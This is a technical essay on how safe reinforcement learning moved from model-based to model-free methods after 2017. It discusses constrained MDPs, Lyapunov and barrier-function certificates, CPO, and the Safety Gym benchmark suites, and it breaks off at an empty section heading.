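# The shift from model-based to model-free safe reinforcement learning since 2017

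## Reinforcement learning under safety limits, with and without a model

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. Safe reinforcement learning adds limits on what the agent may do. For example, a robot arm must not exceed the torque its motors can bear, and a self-driving car must keep its distance from the car ahead. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) defines the goal as maximising performance while satisfying safety constraints during both training and deployment.

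Model-based methods use a function that predicts how the system will respond to an action, while model-free methods learn from experience without one. In *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025, revised 2026), Kushwaha and Biron conclude that the field has "shifted decisively" from model-based to model-free methods since 2017. What that claim means depends on definitions, because researchers use "model" in two senses and "safe" in at least three.

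### The decision problem

The running example in Kushwaha and Biron's review is a standard exercise, a cart on a track with a pole hinged on top. The state consists of four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The action is a horizontal force on the cart. A policy is a rule that assigns each state an action or a set of probabilities over actions. After each action, the environment returns a new state and a reward, which is a number that scores the step, such as one point for every step with the pole upright. A run from start to finish is called an episode.

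The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from that state onwards if it follows a given policy. Later rewards usually count for less, because each is multiplied by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 for every step of delay. When the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action, the problem is a Markov decision process.

Safety enters as a second number, the cost. For the cart it might be 1 at every step where the cart is past its limit on the track or the pole leans too far, and 0 otherwise. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), a framework that Eitan Altman set out in 1999, asks for the policy π with the highest expected reward among those whose expected cost stays within a limit d:

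$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t} r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t} c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d$$

Here s, a, r and c are the state, action, reward and cost at step t, and 𝔼 is the average over all the episodes that the policy might produce. A problem may have several costs, each with its own limit. The designer could instead drop the limit and subtract a weighted cost from the reward, but would then have to guess the weight, and a wrong guess can yield a policy that breaks the original limit.

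Wachi, Shen and Sui point out in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the cost sum has the same form as the reward sum, so the same methods can estimate both. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed making constrained reinforcement learning the standard formalism for safe exploration. However, a CMDP limits only the average cost, so individual trips can exceed the limit. Suppose a fast route has a cost of 50, a slow one has a cost of 0, and the limit is 25. The best policy chooses the fast route at random half the time, even though each fast trip has a cost of twice the limit.

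### What counts as a model

A dynamics model is a function that predicts the next state from the current state and action. For the cart, it could be the textbook equations of motion, with the masses and the pole's length filled in, or a neural network fitted to logged data. Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2020), in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, include both by defining a model as "known or learned". For them, the key property is reversible access. An agent with a model can predict the result of any action in any state, then go back and try a different action, whereas an agent without one has to continue from the state its last action produced.

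A model-based method uses a dynamics model in at least one of its parts, while a model-free method learns from observed transitions without one. Kushwaha and Biron make nearly the same distinction, since their model-based category includes methods that use partial knowledge or approximations of the system.

Control engineers often use "model" in a narrower sense. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) describes control theory as traditionally starting from a given dynamics model and deriving guarantees for known operating conditions. An engineer who has no model may simply mean that nobody has written down the equations, while a machine-learning researcher with the same machine would fit a predictor to its data and call the result model-based. Engineers fit predictors too, but call it system identification. Plenty of work combines the two approaches, using rough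 equations for the part that physics explains and a learned correction for the rest. The boundary between model-based and model-free methods is also blurred. Many model-free algorithms store past transitions and learn from them repeatedly, and Moerland and colleagues call the line between such a store and a model thin.

The broad sense of "model" is better for a claim about trends. Under the narrow sense, a field that replaced textbook equations with learned predictors would seem to have given up models, even though it still used them and now learned them from data.

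### Where the model sits

A safe learning system has a learner, which improves the policy, and a safety mechanism, which enforces the limit or at least pushes the policy towards satisfying it. Either part can use a dynamics model, so calling a system "model-based" does not specify which part uses one.

OpenAI's *Safety Gym*, a suite of simulated tasks for constrained reinforcement learning, comes with test results for systems that use no model, either to learn the policy or to handle safety. They use PPO and TRPO, two policy-gradient algorithms, which estimate from recorded runs how to change the policy's parameters to increase reward. For safety, they add a Lagrangian penalty, so the algorithm trains on reward minus a weighted cost, and the weight rises while the cost exceeds its limit. Reward and cost both come from experience, and no part of the system predicts the next state.

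*End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks* (Cheng, Orosz and colleagues, 2019) uses a model only in the safety mechanism. The learner is again model-free, either TRPO or DDPG. A safety filter between the learner and the machine makes the smallest change to each proposed action that will keep the system in its safe set. The filter predicts the effect of an action using a rough set of equations and a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the error in those equations and the uncertainty of that estimate.

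*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) uses a Gaussian process model both to improve the policy and to check its safety. The model predicts where each action leads. The learner uses the average prediction to estimate long-run performance and improve the policy, while the safety check uses the uncertainty around that prediction to decide which states the policy can handle safely. Berkenkamp and colleagues tested the method on a simulated pendulum, starting from equations that understated its mass and omitted friction.

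In the fourth combination, only the learner uses a model. A policy can train on experience generated by a learned world model, with only a penalty to keep its cost down.

Cheng and colleagues' system is hard to count as either model-free or model-based, because its learner is model-free but its guarantee comes from a model. They state explicitly that model-free algorithms alone offer no such guarantee. A field could move almost entirely to model-free learners and still depend on models for its proofs, so "decisively" might be accurate for the learners but not for the guarantees.

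### Three promises

The CMDP limits average cost, so a policy can meet the limit even if a few of its episodes go badly wrong. For example, if the limit is an undiscounted cost of 25 per episode, a policy with a cost of 0 in 95% of episodes and 500 in the other 5% meets it, because its mean cost is 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 500 = 25. A policy with a cost of 26 in every episode breaks the limit. A short test may well miss the high-cost episodes, since ten independent episodes of the first policy will show no cost at all about 60% of the time.

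A limit on expected cumulative cost is a fairly weak guarantee. Brunke and colleagues sort guarantees into three levels and place this one on the lowest, alongside simple penalties, where constraint satisfaction is "encouraged".

A second kind limits the probability that anything goes wrong during the episode:

$$\Pr\big(s_t \text{ is unsafe at some step } t\big)\le \delta$$

With δ at 1%, this rules out the policy above. But it ignores severity, so a cart that strays over the line for one step in every episode fails, while one that smashes into the end stop in 1% of episodes passes. Where severity matters, researchers sometimes limit the conditional value at risk, which is the average cost over the worst few per cent of episodes. In the example, this average is 500 for the worst 5%.

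The first two promises are connected because the probability of at least one violation cannot exceed the expected number of violations. Wachi and colleagues describe how earlier work used this inequality to replace the second promise with a CMDP-style limit that is easier to handle. If every unsafe step costs 1 and there is no discounting, an expected cost of at most 0.01 keeps the probability of any violation to at most 1%. A limit of 25 gives no useful bound, since a probability is never more than 1. Discounting weakens the connection further, because at γ = 0.99 a crash at step 500 adds less than 0.01 to the sum.

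Brunke and colleagues' middle level of safety, the probabilistic one, requires each constraint to hold with a given probability at each time step. The probability that it holds throughout a run can be much lower. If a system is safe with probability 99.9% at each of 1,000 steps, and the steps are independent, it has a 63% chance of at least one violation.

The third promise is a state-wise constraint, which must hold at every step:

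$$c(s_t,a_t)\le \xi \quad\text{for every } t,\ \text{with probability } 1$$

This form suits limits on a motor's torque or a drug dose, where exceeding the threshold ξ once may do permanent harm. The threshold can also vary from step to step, as a speed limit does along a road. Kushwaha and Biron state that the standard CMDP limit is weaker than this one, and that many CMDP algorithms do not by themselves keep each run inside a safe set.

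In practice, state-wise promises that rest on a learned model hold only with some probability. Cheng and colleagues' filter keeps the system in the safe set with probability 1 − δ, provided that it can always find a suitable action. This δ accounts for the chance that the model's error bounds are wrong, whereas the δ in the second promise accounts for bad luck under a policy that is fully understood.

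### During training and afterwards

Any of these promises can apply to the final policy alone, or to every policy that the agent tries during training. The difference hardly matters in a simulator, where a crash wastes only a little computing time, but it may matter more than anything else on a physical machine. Ray and colleagues observe that most training still happened in simulation when they wrote, and expect a shift to the real world because some things, such as human behaviour, are so hard to simulate.

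Wachi and colleagues record for each algorithm in their survey whether it guarantees safety during training, after convergence, or both. They list Berkenkamp's and Cheng's methods as guaranteeing both, and the Lagrangian versions of PPO and TRPO as guaranteeing neither. Algorithms that learn only from logged data count as safe during training because the agent never interacts with the system.

Cheng and colleagues argue that the gap has a general cause: without a model, an agent has to learn what is unsafe through interaction, so it may break the limit before it has learned to respect it. This is persuasive for an agent that starts with no knowledge, but an agent with a model still needs a safe start. Berkenkamp and colleagues assume an initial policy that already stabilises the system in some small region, and their method expands outwards from there. A dynamics model is one way to supply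 the assumptions and structure in a problem's formal statement, which, as Brunke and colleagues point out, are the only possible source of safety guarantees.

*Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) notes that many benchmarks score the expected reward and cost of the final policy. OpenAI's Safety Gym included a third measure, the average cost over the whole of training. Two algorithms can score the same on the first two measures and differ widely on the third.

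### Certificates

A guarantee about every step has to cover states that the agent has not yet visited, which testing alone cannot do. Control theorists instead use a certificate, a function whose properties, once verified, prove that a system is stable or stays in a safe set.

A Lyapunov function V proves that a system settles. It is zero at the target state s*, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step:

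$$V(s_{t+1}) < V(s_t)\quad\text{whenever } s_t\neq s^{*}$$

Every step lowers V, which is smallest at the target. For a mechanical system, energy is often a good choice of V. If the inequality holds throughout the region where V is below some level, and the dynamics are reasonably smooth, then a system that starts in that region stays there and converges to the target, even if the inequality fails elsewhere. Berkenkamp and colleagues define safety in these terms, so the pendulum must never leave the region from which the policy can bring it upright.

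A barrier function h proves that a system stays inside a safe set. It is zero or positive on that set and negative outside it, and it satisfies

$$h(s_{t+1}) \ge (1-\eta)\,h(s_t),\qquad 0\le\eta\le 1$$

A barrier function limits each step to using up at most a fixed fraction of the remaining safety margin, so a system that starts safe never runs out of margin. If h is the cart's distance from the end of the track and η is 0.1, a cart one metre from the end must still be at least 90 centimetres from it after the next step. (Kushwaha and Biron write the condition with the signs reversed, so that h is negative inside the safe set.) A barrier function does not show that the cart ever comes to rest, since a cart that rolls back and forth forever within its limits also satisfies the condition. Cheng and colleagues use a variant, the control barrier function, which requires only that every safe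 state has at least one action that meets the inequality, and the filter must find such an action.

Both inequalities contain the next state. With a dynamics model, a designer can compute the next state before the agent acts, even from states the agent has never visited. Kushwaha and Biron point out that the inequalities can also be evaluated without a model, on recorded transitions, which makes them usable in model-free training. But a transition can be recorded only after the agent has acted, and recorded transitions, however many there are, can show only that the inequalities held at the sampled points, while the proof needs them to hold across the whole set.

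## Why researchers turned to model-free methods

Although a dynamics model makes safety easier to prove, researchers at the time mostly cited scale and convenience, rather than any fault in models, as their reasons for turning to model-free methods. The design of benchmarks probably mattered too, but this is inferred from dates and design choices, so the evidence is weaker.

### Two papers from May 2017

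Berkenkamp and colleagues released their model-based method in May 2017. The same month, *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduced CPO, a model-free algorithm that adapts TRPO to the CMDP by keeping each policy update within an estimated cost limit.

The model-based method requires the user to know a lot about the machine in advance. Besides the rough equations and the safe starting policy, the user supplies a statistical model whose error bars hold with high probability, a candidate Lyapunov function, and Lipschitz constants, which bound how sharply the dynamics and the policy can change between neighbouring states. Berkenkamp and colleagues argue that this kind of safe learning is impossible without further assumptions. If the dynamics could jump, a slight change in the policy might produce very different behaviour, and the user could learn nothing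 from data on safe states about the states next to them.

With CPO, the user supplies only a simulator that returns a reward and a cost at each step, a limit on the cost, and a neural network to serve as the policy. In theory the first policy should already be within the limit, but if it is not, the algorithm has a recovery step that just lowers the cost. Achiam and colleagues also trained a model to predict the probability that the agent will enter an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps, and they added its output to the cost as a safety margin. This model predicts an event rather than the next state, so it is closer to a cost critic than to a dynamics model.

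Berkenkamp and colleagues describe CPO's guarantee as holding in expectation, whereas their own covers every step with high probability.

The test problems differ even more. A pendulum's state is two numbers, its angle and angular velocity. The largest robot in the CPO experiments, a simulated humanoid, has a state of 102 numbers and an action of 10. Berkenkamp and colleagues verify safety on a grid of states and acknowledge that this method suffers from the "curse of dimensionality". With 100 grid points per dimension, the pendulum needs 10,000 points, the cart and pole need 100 million, and the humanoid would need 10²⁰⁴. They suggest that a grid with adaptive spacing could handle larger systems, but they did not test one.

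Achiam and colleagues give two reasons for their work, neither of them a criticism of models. The first is that designers often find it easier to state a limit than to build safety into the reward. Their experiments support this. When they trained a four-legged robot with a fixed penalty on cost, a weight of 1 produced a policy with massive costs, and a weight of 5 produced one that never learned to earn any reward. The second is that linear programming can solve a small CMDP whose model is known, but methods for high-dimensional control were lacking.

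### The pull of deep reinforcement learning

Deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks to represent policies and value estimates, had by then produced strong results on Atari games played from raw pixels, simulated walking robots and Go. Achiam and colleagues open with these successes and present CPO as a way to add constraints to deep reinforcement learning. Even Berkenkamp and colleagues acknowledge that model-free policy search had worked on problems with continuous states and actions. They add, however, that reinforcement learning was rarely used on physical systems outside academia, mainly because the policies tried during learning could be unsafe.

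The software was also easy to extend. A policy-gradient program already estimates how a change in the policy affects the reward. A second copy of that estimator handles the cost. A Lagrangian method then needs one more line, which adjusts the weight ν on the cost after each round k of training:

$$\nu_{k+1}=\max\big(0,\;\nu_k+\alpha\,(J_C(\pi_k)-d)\big)$$

Here J_C is the measured average cost of the current policy, d is the limit and α is a step size. With a limit of 25 and α at 0.01, an average cost of 45 raises the weight by 0.2, and an average cost of 15 lowers it by 0.1. The rest of the program can stay the same. By contrast, a researcher who wanted a certificate had to write a model, a verifier and a proof that connected them.

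The idea of a learned weight was older than deep learning. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018), another model-free method, cites a 2012 actor-critic algorithm for CMDPs, which trains a policy (the actor) together with a learned estimate of future reward (the critic). By 2017, such algorithms could handle larger problems.

The running time of exact Gaussian-process regression rises with the cube of the number of data points, so the method is practical for the 50 measurements in the pendulum experiment but not for the millions of steps that a policy-gradient algorithm collects. Research on model-based safe learning continued. In *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning*, Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2019) obtained high-probability guarantees throughout learning by planning with a statistical model and always keeping a safe continuation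 available. Their test systems were again a pendulum and a cart with a pole.

The clearest statement of why a researcher would avoid models comes from 2025, when Oh, Nguyen and colleagues wrote in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that safe model-based methods generally need a coarse model, an initial safe set and a backup controller, and that Gaussian processes limit how far these methods scale. They chose model-free learning to avoid these requirements, but their reasons are weak evidence of what researchers were thinking eight years earlier. Their approach also doesn't remove the requirements entirely. Their theorem assumes a perfect safety filter, which blocks exactly those actions that would leave the largest possible safe set, and one kind of filter they review simulates a dynamics model forward.

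### What Safety Gym proposed

On 21 November 2019 OpenAI published Safety Gym, by Ray and colleagues, including Joshua Achiam, the lead author of CPO. They complained that papers used different environments and evaluation procedures, which made methods hard to compare. Safe exploration lacked the shared test suites that other branches of reinforcement learning had.

Ray and colleagues propose standardising constrained reinforcement learning because, they argue, a penalty weight is hard to choose in advance, and a fixed weight does not account for what happens during training, even if the final policy turns out well. A constraint avoids both problems, and it matches the practice of safety engineers, who specify hazards to avoid separately from the job a system has to do. Scale was again an explicit reason, as they state that constrained learning scales to high-dimensional problems with neural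 networks. They say they are not advocating any particular algorithm.

Ray and colleagues also answer an objection from researchers who work on aligning AI with human intentions. A designer can misspecify a cost function as easily as a reward function, so constraints might only move the error from the reward to the cost. They reply that the techniques for learning rewards from human data can also learn costs, and that a learned cost should transfer better between tasks. For example, a rule against striking people applies whatever a robot is assembling. They present the claim about transfer as a conjecture and do not test it.

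### Tasks, scoring and results

Each Safety Gym task puts a simulated robot in a cluttered space. The three robots are Point, which moves in a plane, Car, which has two driven wheels, and Doggo, which has four legs. The robot must move to a series of goals, press a series of buttons or push a box to a series of positions. It may also have to avoid forbidden areas, fragile vases, pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. Every combination of robot and task comes at two levels of clutter, which gives 18 constrained environments. Nine more have no hazards, so researchers can debug the learning algorithm without the safety constraints. The layout changes at random every episode, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising a route.

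The cost is 1 for each step with an unsafe interaction and 0 otherwise. In the published experiments, each episode lasted 1,000 steps, and the limit on average cost per episode was 25. Point and Car agents trained for 10 million steps, and Doggo agents for 100 million.

Ray and colleagues ranked any agent that finished training above the cost limit below every agent that met it. Among agents that met the limit, one dominated another if it was better on final reward or on the average cost over the whole of training, and at least as good on the other. To compare algorithms across tasks, they divided each score by that of unconstrained PPO. A violation of 1 therefore means that the final policy exceeded the limit by as much as PPO did, and a violation of 0 means that it met the limit. These are the averages over all 18 environments, with three training runs in each:

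| Algorithm | Final reward | Final violation | Cost rate over training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

CPO exceeded the limit by more than half the amount that an algorithm with no safety constraint did, while the two Lagrangian baselines nearly met it. This contradicted the original CPO paper, in which Achiam and colleagues gave a Lagrangian method the same kind of policy update as CPO. They found that the Lagrangian method usually ended within the limit but strayed from it during training, whereas CPO stayed close to the limit most of the time. Achiam worked on both papers, so rivalry between groups is unlikely to explain the difference. Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's result to approximation errors and infer that their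 environments were harder. They also left out the predictor that supplied CPO's safety margin and tuned every algorithm by hand, so the comparison is not quite a test of CPO as first published.

The Lagrangian results look less impressive on the tasks with Doggo, the robot with legs. PPO-Lagrangian earned a normalised reward of 0.0 and TRPO-Lagrangian 0.054. They met the limit, or nearly, by making almost no progress on the tasks. CPO earned 0.552 on the same tasks, with a violation of 1.065.

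In 2019, a newcomer could easily see that adding a few lines to standard code limited safety violations better than an algorithm backed by a theorem. This probably encouraged more work of the same kind, although no one appears to have asked the researchers.

### How the design favoured model-free work

After each action in Safety Gym, the agent receives an observation, a reward and a cost. The MuJoCo physics simulator computes the motion, but the interface does not expose the equations. Researchers can still use model-based methods in the broad sense by fitting a model to the recorded transitions. Methods like that of Berkenkamp and colleagues are at a disadvantage, however, because the suite has no ready-made prior model, error bound or safe starting policy. The observations also make these methods harder to apply, because certificates are usually functions of the full state, whereas the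 robot senses its surroundings through simulated lidar, which gives the direction and distance of nearby objects.

The tolerance for violations is just as important. An agent that kept exactly to the average limit throughout 10 million training steps would take 250,000 unsafe steps. A method that guarantees no violations during learning gets some credit in the cost rate, but methods are ranked first by their final policy, and one that cannot run on the task gets no score.

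None of this seems to have been deliberate. Ray and colleagues write in their conclusion that standard model-free methods without a replay buffer (a store of past transitions) are "fundamentally limited" in how far they can reduce violations during training, since they must keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them. They name model-based approaches as particularly interesting for future work, although every baseline they released with their benchmark was model-free.

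### Later suites and libraries

Other researchers soon built on Safety Gym. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022), a survey, describes it as one of the most popular public benchmarks in the field. The survey also describes SafePO, a public collection of mostly ready-to-run algorithms, as a source of on-policy model-free methods. On-policy methods learn only from data that the current policy has just collected.

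*Bullet-Safety-Gym* (Gronauer, 2022) combined tasks from Safety Gym and the CPO experiments into 16 environments. Gronauer's original motive was to avoid MuJoCo, which most existing suites depended on and which was then proprietary, so he used a free physics engine. He tested five policy-gradient algorithms, all model-free, and the Lagrangian version of TRPO again did best overall.

Gronauer went further than Safety Gym by deliberately ignoring violations during training and scoring only the final policy. He defends this as valid when the aim is to train a safe policy in simulation and then transfer it to a machine, which is reasonable if the simulator is accurate. But the score then leaves out violations during training, the measure on which a safe model-based learner would have had the clearest advantage. Gronauer also says that simulation was popular partly because computing power had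 become cheap and widely available.

In 2023 a group at Peking University released a successor suite, which *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents as a unified benchmark for the field. The OmniSafe library supplies algorithms to run on it. The library's documentation page *On-Policy Algorithms* includes a script that runs 20 algorithms, all of them model-free. Four have no safety mechanism, and the other 16 are constrained methods, including CPO and the Lagrangian versions of PPO and TRPO. The results on that page use a cost limit of 25 and 10 million training steps, the same values that Ray and colleagues used for Point and Car in 2019.

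The count of 20 out of 20 covers only the on-policy part of the library, where one would expect to find model-free methods, so it overstates the case. *OmniSafe* (2023), the paper that introduced the library, cites at least three model-based safe methods, including one that combines a learned model with constrained PPO. The count therefore shows how many model-free options a user had, but it is weak evidence of the share of model-based work in the whole library.

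### A benchmark with the equations included

Brunke and colleagues observed in 2021 that simple reinforcement learning environments with constraints and disturbances already existed, but that none had a single interface for both control and reinforcement learning researchers that also exposed what an engineer knows about the system beforehand. *safe-control-gym* (2021) describes the suite they built in response. The suite extends the standard interface so that a program can request the constraints and the symbolic equations of motion. It can also repeatedly apply the same disturbances to the controls, the measurements or the robot's mass properties, so that every method is tested under identical conditions.

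This lets researchers compare a controller derived from equations with a policy trained by trial and error on the same task, using the same measures of performance, safety and data use. According to *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the suite may suit research on transfer to real robots better than Safety Gym, because it can simulate more of the imperfections of physical machines.

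The systems are small, however, consisting of a cart with a pole and a quadrotor that moves in one or two dimensions. A researcher who wanted to show that a method could handle a walking robot or lidar input would still have chosen Safety Gym. The two suites thus reproduced the divide of 2017, since only the small systems came with equations.

### Whether the benchmarks came first

Safety Gym appeared too late to have started the shift. CPO came out 30 months before it, and *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* came out 18 months before it. Ray and colleagues, who introduced Safety Gym, cite a "substantial body of recent work" on satisfying constraints during exploration, with papers from 2017, 2018 and 2019. They also call the CMDP the de facto standard for describing constrained problems. They wanted to standardise work that many researchers were already doing.

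The Safety Gym benchmark may well have sped up the shift. OmniSafe lists ten papers as the sources of its constrained on-policy methods, and dates seven of them to between 2020 and 2022, after Safety Gym's release. A shared test suite could have drawn researchers in, but the same pattern would also be expected if deep reinforcement learning was growing anyway and simulation was getting cheaper. OmniSafe's list cannot separate these explanations, and it includes only the methods that the library's developers chose.

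This history is also hard to use as an explanation for the claim by Kushwaha and Biron. Their review covers methods that build Lyapunov or barrier functions into the learning process, and it excludes papers that used only generic constrained learning without a certificate. Most of the algorithms that spread through Safety Gym and its successors are of the excluded kind. The benchmarks can therefore directly explain the growth of the excluded literature, but they influenced the certificate methods at most indirectly, through shared code, shared tasks and reviewers' expectations.

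The dates alone best support the view that the success of deep reinforcement learning started the move to model-free methods, and that benchmarks such as Safety Gym then made it easier to continue. Counting certificate papers by year and by the benchmark each one used would be a better test. If model-free certificate methods became common mainly among papers that used Safety Gym or its successors, the case that benchmarks contributed to the move would be much stronger.

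## Proofs of safety that use a dynamics model

Lyapunov and barrier inequalities contain the next state, so checking them with a learned model requires allowing for the model's error. Berkenkamp and colleagues bound this error statistically and check a whole region of states before the policy runs. Cheng and colleagues use a similar bound but check only the current state at each step. Shields and predictive filters check states further ahead, but their basic forms assume that the model is correct.

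### From measurements to a verified region

Berkenkamp and colleagues consider a system with no randomness, whose next state is f(s, a). For any state and action, the rough equations and the Gaussian process together give a predicted next state μ(s, a) and an uncertainty σ(s, a), which is small near past measurements and large far from them. The proof assumes that, for some multiplier β,

$$\|f(s,a)-\mu(s,a)\|\le\beta\,\sigma(s,a)\quad\text{for every } s \text{ and } a$$

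with probability at least 1 − δ. This is a joint statement: with that probability, the bound holds for all states, all actions and all rounds of learning at once.

The next step turns a bound on the next state into a bound on the Lyapunov function V. If V changes by at most L_V per unit of distance, its value at the next state is at most

$$U(s,a)=V(\mu(s,a))+L_V\,\beta\,\sigma(s,a)$$

Wherever U(s, a) is less than V(s), the system is sure to move downhill, as long as the error bound holds.

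A computer cannot check infinitely many states, so the algorithm checks a grid on which every state lies within a distance τ of some grid point. To cover the states in between, it asks for a larger decrease at the grid points themselves:

$$U(s,\pi(s))<V(s)-L\tau,\qquad L=L_V L_f(L_\pi+1)+L_V$$

The margin follows from the Lipschitz constants. A move of τ away from a grid point changes V(s) by at most L_V τ. It also changes the policy's action by at most L_π τ, so the next state changes by at most L_f(L_π + 1)τ, and V at the next state by at most L_V times that. The two bounds on the change in V add up to Lτ. If every constant is 1 and τ is 0.01, U has to be at least 0.03 below V at each grid point. Halving τ halves the margin, but the number of grid points grows by a factor of 4 for a pendulum and 16 for a cart and pole.

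The algorithm then finds the largest c for which every grid point with V(s) ≤ c passes the test. By the usual Lyapunov argument, a system that starts in the region V(s) ≤ c stays there and settles at the target. A state outside the region may also pass the test, but that doesn't prove it is safe, because its next state could fail.

So far the policy is fixed, and improving it requires data on other actions. An exploratory action may raise V as long as the system stays inside the verified region, meaning U(s, a) ≤ c, because the current policy can bring the system back from there. If c is 1 and V is 0.5 at the current state, an action with U = 0.9 fails the decrease test but is acceptable as a single experiment. Among the state-action pairs that meet this condition, the algorithm chooses the one with the widest bounds, drives the system to that state under the current policy, tries the action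 and records the result.

The new measurement reduces the uncertainty nearby, which lowers U, so more grid points can pass and c can rise. The algorithm updates the policy and repeats the process. If an update shrinks the region, the user can go back to the previous policy, which is still safe. Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that after a finite number of measurements the algorithm has identified at least as many safe pairs as an oracle that starts from the same safe set and can learn V at the next state to within a small error.

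This last result applies only to an idealised algorithm, because finding the policy with the largest verified region is intractable. The practical version trains a neural network policy by gradient descent on predicted long-run cost plus a penalty for breaking the decrease condition, then computes the verified region for the resulting policy. The safety proof still applies to this version, but the exploration proof does not.

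In the pendulum experiment, the motor was too weak to recover the pendulum beyond a certain angle. The pendulum never fell during learning, and after 50 measurements the verified region had grown while remaining inside the true one. However, Berkenkamp and colleagues found the theoretical value of β too conservative and set it to 2. The joint guarantee therefore does not cover the experiment because, as they acknowledge, this value gives a high probability of decrease at each state separately rather than at all states jointly.

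### What fails without each assumption

Some of the assumptions only affect how much the algorithm can achieve. Without a safe starting policy, it cannot certify a first experiment, so learning never begins. The starting policy also covers the states closest to the target, where V is smaller than the margin Lτ and no grid point can pass. Kushwaha and Biron consider this dependence on a safe starting policy one of the main open problems for Lyapunov methods.

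A poorly chosen Lyapunov function V does not compromise safety, but the verified region has to be a level set of V, so if V has the wrong shape, that region may cover only a small part of a large safe region. The exploration proof also assumes that the system can reach any state in the verified region, and some uncertainty remains if it cannot.

Other assumptions make the guarantee false if they are wrong. If β is too small, a state can pass the test although the true next state lies uphill, and nothing in the algorithm reveals the mistake in advance. Berkenkamp and colleagues give a formula for a sufficient β:

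$$\beta = B+4\omega\sqrt{I+1+\ln(1/\delta)}$$

Here ω bounds the measurement noise, and I measures how much the data could reveal about the model error. B limits how large and irregular that error can be, as measured using the Gaussian process's kernel, the function that specifies how similar two states are assumed to be. Requiring more confidence changes the bound little, since lowering δ from 5% to 1% raises the logarithm only from 3.0 to 4.6. But the user has to choose B before seeing the data, and the guarantee doesn't hold if B is too low. A neural world model trained only for accurate prediction doesn't come with a comparable bound.

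Lipschitz constants that are too low have a similar effect, because the margin fails to cover the states between grid points. Some machines have no finite constant. For example, the velocity of a walking robot's leg changes almost instantly when the foot hits the ground. The theorem also assumes that the dynamics are deterministic, but a gust of wind could push the system uphill from a state that passed the check.

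A user can test a starting policy on the machine, but the error bound and the Lipschitz constants are harder to check because they describe behaviour in states the system has not visited.

### The barrier filter as a small optimisation

Cheng and colleagues avoid the grid by checking only the state that the system is in. They write the next state as

$$s_{t+1}=f(s_t)+g(s_t)\,a_t+d(s_t)$$

where f and g now come from the rough equations, with g giving the effect of the action, and d is the unknown error. After each step, they subtract the predicted next state from the observed one to get a measurement of d, and fit the Gaussian process to these measurements.

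When the learner proposes an action, the filter computes the smallest correction that satisfies the barrier inequality for all but the most unlikely values of d and keeps the action within the limits of the motors. If the proposed action already meets these constraints, the correction is zero. Cheng and colleagues use barrier functions that are linear in the state, and the predicted next state is linear in the action, so the constraints are linear in the action. This makes the problem a quadratic program, a standard type of optimisation problem that a computer can solve at every time step.

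For example, suppose a position x must stay at or below 1, so h = 1 − x, and the next h must be at least half the current one. The model predicts that an action u moves the system from x to x + 0.4u. At x = 0.8, h is 0.2, so the next position can be at most 0.9. The learner proposes u = 0.5, which would take the system to 1.0. The filter reduces this to 0.25, the largest action that satisfies the condition.

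If the true gain, the distance moved per unit of action, is 1.0 instead of 0.4, the corrected action takes the system to 0.8 + 0.25 = 1.05. This breaks the limit, even though the action satisfied the condition in the model. A designer who knows only that the gain is between 0.4 and 1.0 can plan for the worst case, which allows no more than u = 0.1. This is safe for every gain in the range, but if the gain is 0.4, the system moves only to 0.84. With an accurate model, the filter would let h shrink from 0.2 to 0.05 in two steps, while the cautious filter takes seven.

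The barrier condition itself gives some protection against errors in the predicted gain. According to the model, the largest action the filter allows uses up a fraction η of the margin, where η is the parameter from the barrier inequality (0.5 here). If the true gain is r times the predicted one, that action uses up ηr of the margin, so the system breaks the limit only if r is greater than 1/η. In the example, the filter can therefore tolerate a gain of up to 0.8, twice the predicted value. With η at 0.1 it could tolerate ten times the predicted value, but the system would then use at most a tenth of its margin per step even if the model were perfect.

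### Learning behind the filter

A filter can also interfere with learning, because the learner proposes one action and the system executes another. If the learner keeps proposing to drive into an obstacle and the filter keeps steering around it, the next update starts from the unsafe proposal. Cheng and colleagues address this by adding the filter's past corrections to the learner's policy, so each update starts from the actions the system took. A second neural network approximates the sum of these corrections, since storing every earlier policy would be impractical. The safety guarantee still holds with this approximation because the filter checks the final action, but TRPO's performance guarantee may no longer hold.

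They tested the method in two simulations. In the first, a pendulum had to stay within 1 radian of upright. Under the first policy, it hovered near the edge of that range, where the filter held it. By the end of training, the policy brought it upright and the filter no longer intervened. In the second, the agent controlled the fourth of five cars in traffic and had to stay at least 2 metres from its neighbours. No filtered run broke this limit, while almost all runs with unfiltered TRPO or DDPG had collisions, even late in training. DDPG never learned to drive well, with or without the filter, but the filtered version still kept the required distance, which supports the claim that safety does not depend on how well the learner performs.

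### Errors in the effect of an action

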